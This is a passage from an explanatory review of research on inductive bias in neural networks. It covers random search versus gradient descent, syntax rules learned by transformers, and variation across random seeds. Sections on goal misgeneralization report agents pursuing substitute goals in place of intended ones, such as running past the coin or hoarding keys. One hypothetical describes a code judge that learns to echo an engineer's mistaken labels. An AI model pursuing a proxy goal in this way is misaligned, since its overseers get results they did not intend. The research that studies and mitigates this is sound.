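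Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1. The range doesn't affect Guess and Check, because doubling all the weights in a layer of these ReLU networks doubles the outputs without changing which class scores highest. But it strongly affects SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is already close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training then effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still very close to some of the examples.

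Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks each from SGD and Guess and Check, all fitted to the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting range, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With a standard, smaller range, SGD reached 96.3 per cent and Guess and Check stayed at 82.8 per cent. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so Guess and Check achieved 32.8 of the 46.3 points that SGD gained over chance with the smaller range, or about 71 per cent.

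They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already made no training errors. Further training raised the test accuracy of nearly all of them, to about the level SGD reaches from an ordinary start. For these tiny training sets, the networks that generalize best occupy only a small part of the space of weights that fit the data, and SGD moves towards them. This contradicts the volume hypothesis as a general claim, though Guess and Check alone still achieved most of the above-chance accuracy.

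Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks, using three architectures and up to 32 training images. Wider networks did better under SGD but hardly any better under Guess and Check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse under Guess and Check, and worse or the same under SGD. They attribute this harm to the architecture, but note that depth is known to help when there is enough data.

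Chiang and colleagues reported that width also improved random search. They compared networks with equal training loss after dividing the outputs by a measure of the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein showed that the trend reverses if the outputs are divided by the network's sensitivity to its input instead. Peleg and Hein's main comparison is easier to trust because it averages the test accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data, which doesn't require rescaling the outputs.

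### What mathematicians have proved about random search

Width and depth also have different effects in matrix factorization, the simplest setting that allows proofs. The model is a product of several matrices, and training adjusts them until the product matches some measurements of an unknown matrix. Depth is the number of matrices, and width is the size of the inner ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky et al., 2025) proves that Guess and Check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases, and that it can do worse than gradient descent.

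Properties of random matrices make these directions plausible. Researchers usually assume that the unknown matrix has low rank, which means that combinations of a few rows produce all the others. A product of very wide random matrices resembles a table of independent random numbers, which isn't biased toward low rank, but a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one. Depth therefore creates a prior that suits the task, and width removes it. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so we can't conclude from either result what depth does to random search in general.

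Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the strongest general result in favour of random search. They consider ReLU networks with W units in each of D layers and choose uniformly at random among all weights, within a fixed range, that fit n training examples to a given precision. Suppose that a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could compute the target function. Then, with high probability, the random network is wrong on at most a fraction of new inputs proportional to

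w × d × W × D / n,

up to logarithmic factors. "Wrong" here means outside the chosen precision. Classical bounds depend instead on the capacity of the whole large network, which grows at least with its total number of weights, roughly W² × D.

The proof counts the ways the large network can contain the small one. In each layer, w units compute the small network's function. The weights that feed into those units have to stay near particular values, so that the other units do not interfere, but all the remaining weights can take any value. If W is 1,000, D is 10 and w is 10, this constrains about 100,000 weights out of 10 million, so the simple function has a very large volume. Buzaglo and colleagues had already proved this in 2024 for weights limited to a discrete set of values. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that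 slightly different weights compute nearly the same function. This step adds the factor d.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some wrong labels, which the random network has to reproduce. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error on new inputs is at most about W × ε, again up to logarithmic factors and given enough data. In a network 1,000 units wide, the bound guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

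The theorem shows that ordinary architectures can generalize without help from an optimizer. It does not establish how well gradient descent would do on the same data, and because the guarantee is for large n, the two methods could still differ greatly when data are scarce. The bound also weakens as W increases, which is compatible with width being harmful in matrix factorization.

### Estimating volumes with methods from physics

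*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) studies a small network that separates points on a spiral. It estimates the volume of weights with a given training and test performance, and calls the logarithm of this volume entropy. Zhang adapted the method from one physicists use to count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy, even when that energy is too rare for random sampling to find. Among networks with no training errors, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it increased with depth.

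*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four larger tasks with a related method that moves the weights as if they were particles. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did as well as or better than those SGD found. The 2026 journal version reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks and that in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

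This result seems to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used networks in which each weight is either −1 or 1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The *Wang–Landau method* estimates g with a random walk:

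1. Begin with some setting of the weights. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and start a count of visits to each pair.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to its count of visits.
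5. When the counts are nearly equal, for example when none is below 80 per cent of the average, replace f by its square root, clear the counts and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

If one pair contains 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk at first reaches it far more often, but every visit raises its estimate and makes the next visit less likely. The walk visits the two equally often only when the first pair's estimate is about 1,000 times the second's, so the final estimates are proportional to the true numbers of settings. Gradually reducing f makes the estimates more precise.

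Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. They limited the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracies around the most common one. The longest run still took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks fell so quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy that random search would almost certainly find one close to it. The "random" columns below give this most common accuracy.

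For comparison, they trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent suited to binary weights. "Full gradient" means each step used all the training examples, and "SGD" means each step used a small batch. Both used the Adam optimizer. The figures are test accuracies in per cent for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Training images | Network | MNIST: random | MNIST: SGD | MNIST: full gradient | Fashion: random | Fashion: SGD | Fashion: full gradient |
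|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 46.2 | 55.2 | 32.4 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 33.4 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
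| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.6 |

Both tasks have ten classes, so guessing scores 10 per cent. For the base network on MNIST with 30 images, random search achieves (28.5 − 10)/(55.9 − 10), or about 40 per cent, of SGD's above-chance accuracy. With 600 images, the share is (75.0 − 10)/(81.7 − 10), or about 91 per cent. Relative to full-gradient training, the share rises from 38 to 83 per cent. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as the amount of data grows.

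Whether gradient descent's advantage over random search shrinks with more images depends on whether we compare accuracy or errors, and on which form of gradient descent we use. With 30 images, random search makes about 1.7 times as many test errors as full-gradient training on this task. With 300 images the ratio is 2.0, and with 600 it is 2.2. Against SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The accuracy gap in percentage points has to close eventually if both methods approach perfect accuracy, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other.

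From 30 to 300 images, the gap in points shrinks in all 12 comparisons of random search with a gradient method. From 300 to 600, it widens in four of them, three of which involve the deeper network. For that network on MNIST, the gap between random search and full-gradient training grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Repeated training runs often differed by several points, so the widening could be noise, but the narrowing after 300 images is equally uncertain in some of the other comparisons.

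The amount of data may not be the only reason Yang and colleagues found an advantage for random networks. Pakman and colleagues say those experiments fall in the range of larger training sets, but in their own table random search does worse than gradient descent in every row, even with 600 images. Yang and colleagues used continuous weights and compared networks at low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and required only that networks classify every training example correctly. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results. The largest network in the table has 151,862 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Pakman and colleagues say they do not aim to model modern large-scale training.

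They also question whether volume explains anything by itself, since the same region of weights can generalize well on one task and badly on another. In their view, good solutions occupy large volumes when the task has a simple answer, because the architecture is biased toward simple functions.

### The volume around one trained network

Neither Guess and Check nor the Wang–Landau method can handle a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained model's weights. They move away from those weights in many random directions and measure how far they can go in each before the model's predictions change by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the surrounding region where predictions stay nearly the same.

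For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance that a random draw from the starting distribution lands in the region is about one in 10^360,000,000, so Guess and Check will never find such a model. Specifying the region with a code based on that distribution would take about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights.

This doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative sizes of the regions that fit the training data. All of those regions could be this small. The figure is also not the prior probability of the function, because distant settings of the weights can compute the same function. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, produces one such setting.

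A better test compares a model that generalizes well with one that doesn't. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the usual way, and a "poisoned" version whose training also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fit the normal training data. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For most of training, however, its region was larger than the normal network's, because the poisoning slowed its learning and volume tends to shrink as a network learns. A large volume therefore indicates good generalization only among networks that fit the data about equally well.

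The estimates could be far off, because a few directions in which the region extends unusually far contribute most of its volume, and random directions almost always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by choosing directions using information that the Adam optimizer collects during training, but they do not know how accurate the improved estimates are.

They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training draws networks from the exact Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's volume, while the optimizer determines which point within the region it reaches. They also suggest, without testing it, that adaptive optimizers such as Adam sometimes generalize worse than SGD because they partly cancel the architecture's preference for simple functions.

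### What the order of learning adds

Guess and Check produces a complete function in a single draw. Gradient descent builds its function gradually, so it can learn one pattern before another and stop before it has learned them all. This could introduce a bias that isn't in the prior over functions.

A linear model shows how the order arises. Let the model predict w·x for an input x, with labels of 1 and −1, and start with all the weights w at zero. Let b be the average of label times input, and let C be the table of average products between pairs of input features. For squared error, each step with learning rate η changes the weights to

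w + η(b − Cw).

The first step gives w = ηb. If both classes have the same number of examples, b is half the difference between their average inputs, so the weights depend only on how the class averages differ. The second step gives 2ηb − η²Cb, which also depends on how the features vary together. The simplest statistics of the data therefore affect the model first.

Some combinations of features also take much longer to learn than others. With small steps, the remaining error along a direction in which C has strength h shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht), where t is training time. At t = 5, less than 1 per cent of the error remains in a direction with strength 1, while 95 per cent remains in a direction with strength 0.01. If training stops then, the model has learned the first pattern and almost nothing of the second, even if both would help to predict the labels.

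Deep networks learn in a similar order, though they do not follow these equations exactly. Arpit and colleagues (2017), cited by Pakman and colleagues, found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize noise. In classification, once a network learns a pattern that predicts every training label correctly, the gradients shrink and there is little pressure to learn anything else. Gradient descent can thus strengthen the architecture's existing preference for simple functions. None of the comparisons with random search measures how much of the optimizer's advantage comes from this ordering. Peleg and Hein point to a different property of SGD, which places the decision boundary farther from the training examples than random search does. The two explanations may overlap.

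The bias of gradient descent can also hurt generalization. In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares this to a liquid that cools too fast and hardens into glass before its atoms can settle into a crystal. On this account, gradient-based optimizers reduce the loss so quickly that they trap the network among solutions that do not generalize. An experimental optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method, which explores the weights more widely, removed the delay.

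After grokking, the training method can affect how a network responds to further training even when it doesn't affect test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained on modular arithmetic by AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with networks sampled from the most common solutions. Both kinds generalized perfectly at first. After they had to memorize new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task and the AdamW networks about 75 per cent.

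## Training on data that fit two rules or two goals

Random search is practical only for small networks and small training sets. To study the inductive bias of larger networks, researchers usually keep gradient descent and control the data instead. They train a network on examples for which two rules give the same answer, then test it on examples for which the answers differ. Since the training data fit both rules, the rule the network follows in the test should reflect its inductive bias. Li and colleagues used this design in their experiments with parentheses.

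The conclusion depends on two controls. Researchers have to check that the network can learn both rules, usually by adding training examples that only one of them fits. If the network still can't learn a rule, its use of the other may reflect a lack of ability rather than a preference. Researchers also need a baseline, the score of a model that ignores the intended rule, which is often well above zero. For example, a model that picks at random between two candidate answers is right half the time, and a game character that ignores coins still collects some by chance.

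### Forming questions in English

English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", to the front. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" Two rules fit this example. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the phrases nest. The rules also agree on "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", where the main clause's auxiliary comes first. They disagree on "The dog that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

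The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear very few questions of this last kind but still follow the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias towards it. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) tested whether transformers have such a bias. They left all sentences with a relative clause (such as "that can swim") in the subject out of the training questions, then tested networks on those sentences. They trained each architecture from ten random starts.

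On new sentences of the familiar kind, every architecture got at least 95 per cent of the questions completely right. On sentences where the rules disagree, none succeeded at getting the whole question right, so Petty and Frank counted how often the first word was correct. The transformers' median score was 0.03 per cent. Picking at random between the two auxiliaries would have scored about 50 per cent, so this is a strong preference for the linear rule. One type of recurrent network had a median of 32.9 per cent.

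Transformers also followed linear rules in three other tasks: changing the tense of a verb, negating a sentence, and working out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank found no helpful bias in the architecture, so they concluded that the good grammar of large language models comes mainly from their huge training sets.

### How the objective changes the result

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, showed that this preference depends on the training objective, which defines the loss that training reduces. Petty and Frank had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, in which the network reads the statement and the loss depends only on how well it predicts the question. With a language-modelling objective, the loss also depends on how well the network predicts each word of the statement from the words before it.

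Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five random starts for each combination. Nearly all the networks were almost perfect on familiar kinds of sentence. On sentences where the rules disagree, only language modelling consistently produced high scores for the hierarchical rule. Its average for English questions was 76 per cent, and some runs reached 100 per cent. They also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of the networks trained with other objectives, but none matched this average. A recurrent network also followed the hierarchical rule after language modelling, but not after sequence-to-sequence training.

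The closest comparison is between language modelling and a variant that uses the same type of network and the same text but ignores errors in predicting the statement. On English questions, the variant did best with 12 layers, averaging 60 per cent, and three of its five runs followed the hierarchical rule perfectly. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, some versions of the variant did as well as full language modelling. Predicting the statement helps, but it isn't always necessary.

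The change of objective matters because half of the training examples involve copying a statement rather than forming a question, and some of these statements do have a relative clause in the subject. A network with a sequence-to-sequence objective can copy "The dog that can swim will bark" word by word without analyzing its structure. A language model also has to predict the statement when it first appears, which is easier if it has learned which noun belongs to which verb. It can then use what it learned to form questions.

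On this account, the hierarchical preference arises because the training signal favours learning the structure of statements, and an inductive bias towards reusing what the network has learned extends that structure to questions. Petty and Frank's result holds for transformers that learn to predict only the question, so it does not show that transformers have a linear bias under every objective.

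Researchers can isolate the effect of architecture by holding the training objective fixed. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained language models with about 200,000 weights each. In some of the models, a *stack* replaced ordinary attention in one or two layers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases. One transformer with a stack assigned an average probability of 32 per cent to the complete question that the hierarchical rule requires. Networks in earlier work typically got 0 per cent of complete questions right.

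The ordinary transformer seemed to favor different rules on different measures. It was more likely to begin a question with the verb that the hierarchical rule moves, but when its complete question matched one of the rules, it more often matched the linear one. On a version of the tense task, all the transformers, with or without a stack, favored the linear rule.

A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that chose the hierarchical verb in 30 per cent of the test questions and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. It scored 100 per cent with one selection of heads and 0 per cent with another, though with the second it was still perfect on familiar sentences. They could find both selections throughout most of training, but the same procedure found neither in networks with random weights.

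They then added 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 original examples. After a few thousand steps, the full network followed that rule perfectly, and the researchers could no longer find heads that implemented the linear rule. So when the training data fit two competing rules, a test score may show only which one dominates at that point in training.

### Comparing the rules as grammars

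Ahuja and colleagues argue that when a network has to model whole sentences, a simplicity bias should favour the hierarchical rule, even though the linear rule for questions seems simpler. They tested this on agreement between nouns and verbs. In "the dog near the cats barks", the verb agrees with its subject, "dog", as the hierarchical rule requires. A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun would produce "bark". The training data included only sentences for which both rules give the same verb form, such as "the dog near the cat barks".

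They wrote a grammar for each rule and used Bayes' rule to compare the grammars. The prior favours small grammars. Each extra category of phrase, and each extra way of expanding a category, halves a grammar's prior probability, and spelling out the expansions lowers it further. The likelihood is the probability of the training data under the grammar. The data are sentence patterns such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".

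They also included two extreme grammars. One lists every training pattern and allows nothing else. The other, called one-state, lets any kind of word follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms of the probabilities, so less negative numbers are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 patterns | Likelihood, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
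| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits the data better by 23 units, but the hierarchical grammar has a 252-unit advantage in the prior and so scores better overall by 229. The hierarchical grammar is smaller because it can describe a noun phrase once and use it in several places. It needs 25 categories and 38 rules, compared with 41 and 63 for the linear grammar. With only 12 patterns, reusing phrases helps less, and the one-state grammar scores best overall.

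Consistent with this, transformers trained as language models on sentences from the 120 patterns chose the verb that agrees with the subject almost every time. Those trained on the 12 patterns did so about half the time, as expected from the one-state grammar, which has no rule for agreement.

Ahuja and colleagues also checked a third rule, agreement with the first noun in the sentence, because it too would produce the correct main verb every time. The first-noun rule scores 33 per cent on a stricter measure that requires every verb in the sentence to be correct. The transformers trained on 120 patterns scored substantially higher.

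The winning grammars did not change when Ahuja and colleagues varied how strongly the prior favored small grammars. However, the result depends on counting each pattern once. The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 patterns. If each pattern counted 11 times or more, the linear grammar's 23-unit advantage in fit would outweigh its disadvantage in the prior. If each counted 417 times, the list of patterns would beat both grammars. The researchers count patterns to compare sentence structures without the influence of word frequencies, but a network's loss depends on every sentence. They present their result as a correlation, and it rests on two datasets. It makes the hierarchical preference less surprising but does not show that transformers weigh simplicity against fit in this way.

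### An agent that runs past the coin

The same design works for goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

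The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, which confirms that agents of this kind can learn to pursue the coin.

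In the game *CoinRun*, a character that keeps running right will touch many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that ignores the screen and switches at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. Without this baseline, the agent's score could look like evidence that it often aims for the coin.

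The 3.63-point difference is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it may not come from the agent pursuing coins. The trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and pits, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also observed it jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind the agent. An agent that they trained to pursue the coin, using their own commercial method, got it in 71.70 per cent of levels, so even an agent with the intended goal can score far below 100 per cent.

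Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have somewhat influenced their behavior.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found contrary evidence. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then trained controllers to choose which agent acted at each step. A controller given the game screen chose the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the first agent's internal state chose the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. This second controller seemed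 to respond to ledges, where the coin often was.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, and trying to recover the coin's position from that state would be a more direct test. If they are right, the agent had learned to detect only what it needed to reach the end of the level, so it never chose between going to the coin and going to the right-hand side.

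It is then debatable whether the agent has the wrong goal or lacks an ability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would make it do the task well. The experiment with 2 per cent random coins doesn't settle the question, because those agents had random coins throughout training.

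The coin was always next to a wall, so the agent could also have learned "go to the wall" rather than "get the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, which supports "go right". But the agent was trained together with a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

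Langosco and colleagues attribute this mismatch to different inductive biases in the two components. But the comparison doesn't hold the training signal fixed, because the critic learns to predict reward, while the component that chooses actions learns from the critic's estimates.

In other games, agents went to the corner of a maze where the cheese had always been during training, or chose objects by colour rather than shape. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce went on to collect far more keys than they could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognize than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. Collecting a key, for example, marks progress before the agent opens any chest.

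### When a few levels distinguish the goals

Training may not remove a substitute goal if too few levels conflict with it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. If a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing and the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops once an agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible can therefore end with this agent if α is no larger than ε. For example, if 2 per cent of levels are distinguishing, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.05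 of the best average need not eliminate it.

By this argument, the unintended goal can survive training, but whether it does depends on the inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three maze games. In two of them, agents trained in the standard way pursued the substitute goal until α reached about 10 per cent. In the third, where the substitute goal was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

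They compared standard training with methods based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward that the agent gets:

regret(agent, level) = best expected reward in the level − agent's expected reward in the level

*Minimax regret* training tries to minimize the largest regret over all levels. In the paper's main setting, the agent can see the whole level, so an ideal agent could have zero regret everywhere. Any agent within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. An agent that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it can't meet this bound.

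In practice, a second algorithm searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the two goals. The most powerful version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible reward in each, worked well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

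More realistic versions have to estimate the best possible reward, for example by taking the highest reward from any attempt at the level. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate is too low and the regret seems small. In the game with keys and chests, one method that used this estimate did worse than standard training. The approach also needs a way to find or create distinguishing levels, and it assumes that the reward in those levels correctly reflects the intended goal.

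These methods change the training signal by making rare conflicting data common. They do not try to make the learning process prefer the intended goal when the data are ambiguous. The share of conflicting levels needed to change a goal therefore depends on the training method as well as the agent. In the cheese game, it was about 10 per cent under standard training and no more than 1 per cent under regret-based training.

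### Ambiguity that is only apparent

All of these experiments depend on the training data being as ambiguous as the researchers intended. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this ambiguity strictly for goals. Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals if, in every situation that training covers, exactly the same strategies are optimal for both. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is fully capable in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't give the probability of this outcome. Real training methods don't produce all such agents with equal probability, and their inductive bias determines which goal is more likely.

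One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If every label is accurate, the data fit both "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say". The two goals give different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes when labelling the training data, the second goal fits the data better. A researcher who overlooked these mistakes would wrongly attribute the system's imitation of the engineer to inductive bias.

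Some well-known examples of goal misgeneralization do not meet the strict definition. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present almost throughout. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The training rewards did distinguish apples from shields, but an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in such short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, so the original result reflects a weak training signal as well as an inductive bias.

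In the data on English questions, the statements that the network had to copy also affected which rule it learned. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept all the ambiguous questions, changed only these statements, and trained language models from 50 random starts on each version. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions when no copied statement had a relative clause in its subject, but the networks strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one. Every network was perfect on familiar kinds of sentence.

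The copied statements never show how to form a question, so they do not directly favour either rule, but they determined which one the networks learned. A hierarchical result on the original data is therefore not evidence that transformers have a bias towards the hierarchical rule without help from the data. The experiment does support the idea that networks reuse structure from one task in another, which is a different kind of inductive bias.

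Qin and colleagues found a similar effect in a verb-tense task where every training sentence fitted both rules. Some sentences had a phrase between the subject and the verb ("the keys to the cabinets are here") and others had a clause ("the keys that unlock the cabinets are here"). When only 5 per cent of sentences had the clause, most networks did worse than chance on test sentences with the phrase, which indicates that they followed the linear rule. As the share rose towards 50 per cent, most networks followed the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence. Two training sets can therefore be equally ambiguous about the final verb but lead to opposite preferences, because language models also learn from the other words.

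Test sentences can also differ from the training sentences in ways the researchers did not intend. DuSell and Cotterell left an existing German task out of their main results for this reason. The task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, and the linear rule was to move the second noun phrase to the front. This phrase was always a direct object in training, but in the test it followed a preposition and had different case endings. A network could therefore avoid the linear answer just because the phrase looked unfamiliar, and this would look like a bias toward the hierarchical rule.

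Ordinary text is harder to make ambiguous. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes an attempt using Wikipedia articles in English, German, Russian and Japanese. The researchers used software to analyze the grammar of each sentence and removed those that supported only the hierarchical rule. For comparison, they made a second collection of the same size in which such sentences replaced some of the ambiguous ones. A difference between models trained on the two collections measures the effect of the signal. It is riskier to attribute what models learn from the first collection to inductive bias, because the software can miss some of the evidence, and because sentences can influence which rule a network learns without directly supporting either, as Qin and colleagues' copied statements show. It is riskier still when researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model on ambiguous data, since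 its pretraining text may already have favoured one of the rules.

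## Repeating the training run with a new random seed

If a network is trained once on ambiguous data, the rule it follows in the test may be due to chance. To check this, researchers repeat the training and change only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in a run.

### What the seed changes and how to read the outcome

When training starts from scratch, the seed usually sets the initial weights, the order of the examples and which units *dropout* randomly switches off at each step. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which actions the agent tries. In fine-tuning, it changes much less. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the data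 order and the starting weights of a small output layer.

If runs with different seeds agree on cases the training data don't settle, they probably share a systematic bias. This bias could come from the architecture, the optimizer, inherited weights or a hint in the data that the researchers overlooked. If the runs disagree, the outcome depends on chance or on the path of training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process.

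The BERT copies showed both patterns. On new examples of the familiar kind, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". No copy got more than 4 per cent of these passive examples right, so the error was systematic. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The average was 19 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the copies tended to make the same kind of error here too, but some made it far more often than others.

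McCoy and colleagues suggest that such variation reflects a weak inductive bias, which leaves training about equally likely to reach many different solutions. Seeds can disagree even when there is a bias. If training behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior, the share of seeds that learn a function estimates its posterior probability. Under the invented prior in the three-bit example, about 60 of 100 networks would copy the first bit and about 20 would compute the majority. That 3:1 ratio corresponds to a bias of about 1.6 bits toward copying.

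### Differences between runs and variation within a run

A trained agent can also act differently from one test to the next. Let p_s be the probability that the agent from seed s chooses an object by colour rather than shape, and let p be the average of p_s across seeds. If we record a choice by colour as 1 and a choice by shape as 0, the total variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of p_s across seeds + average of p_s(1 − p_s)

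The first part is the variance between seeds and the second is the variance within them. The numbers in this table are invented.

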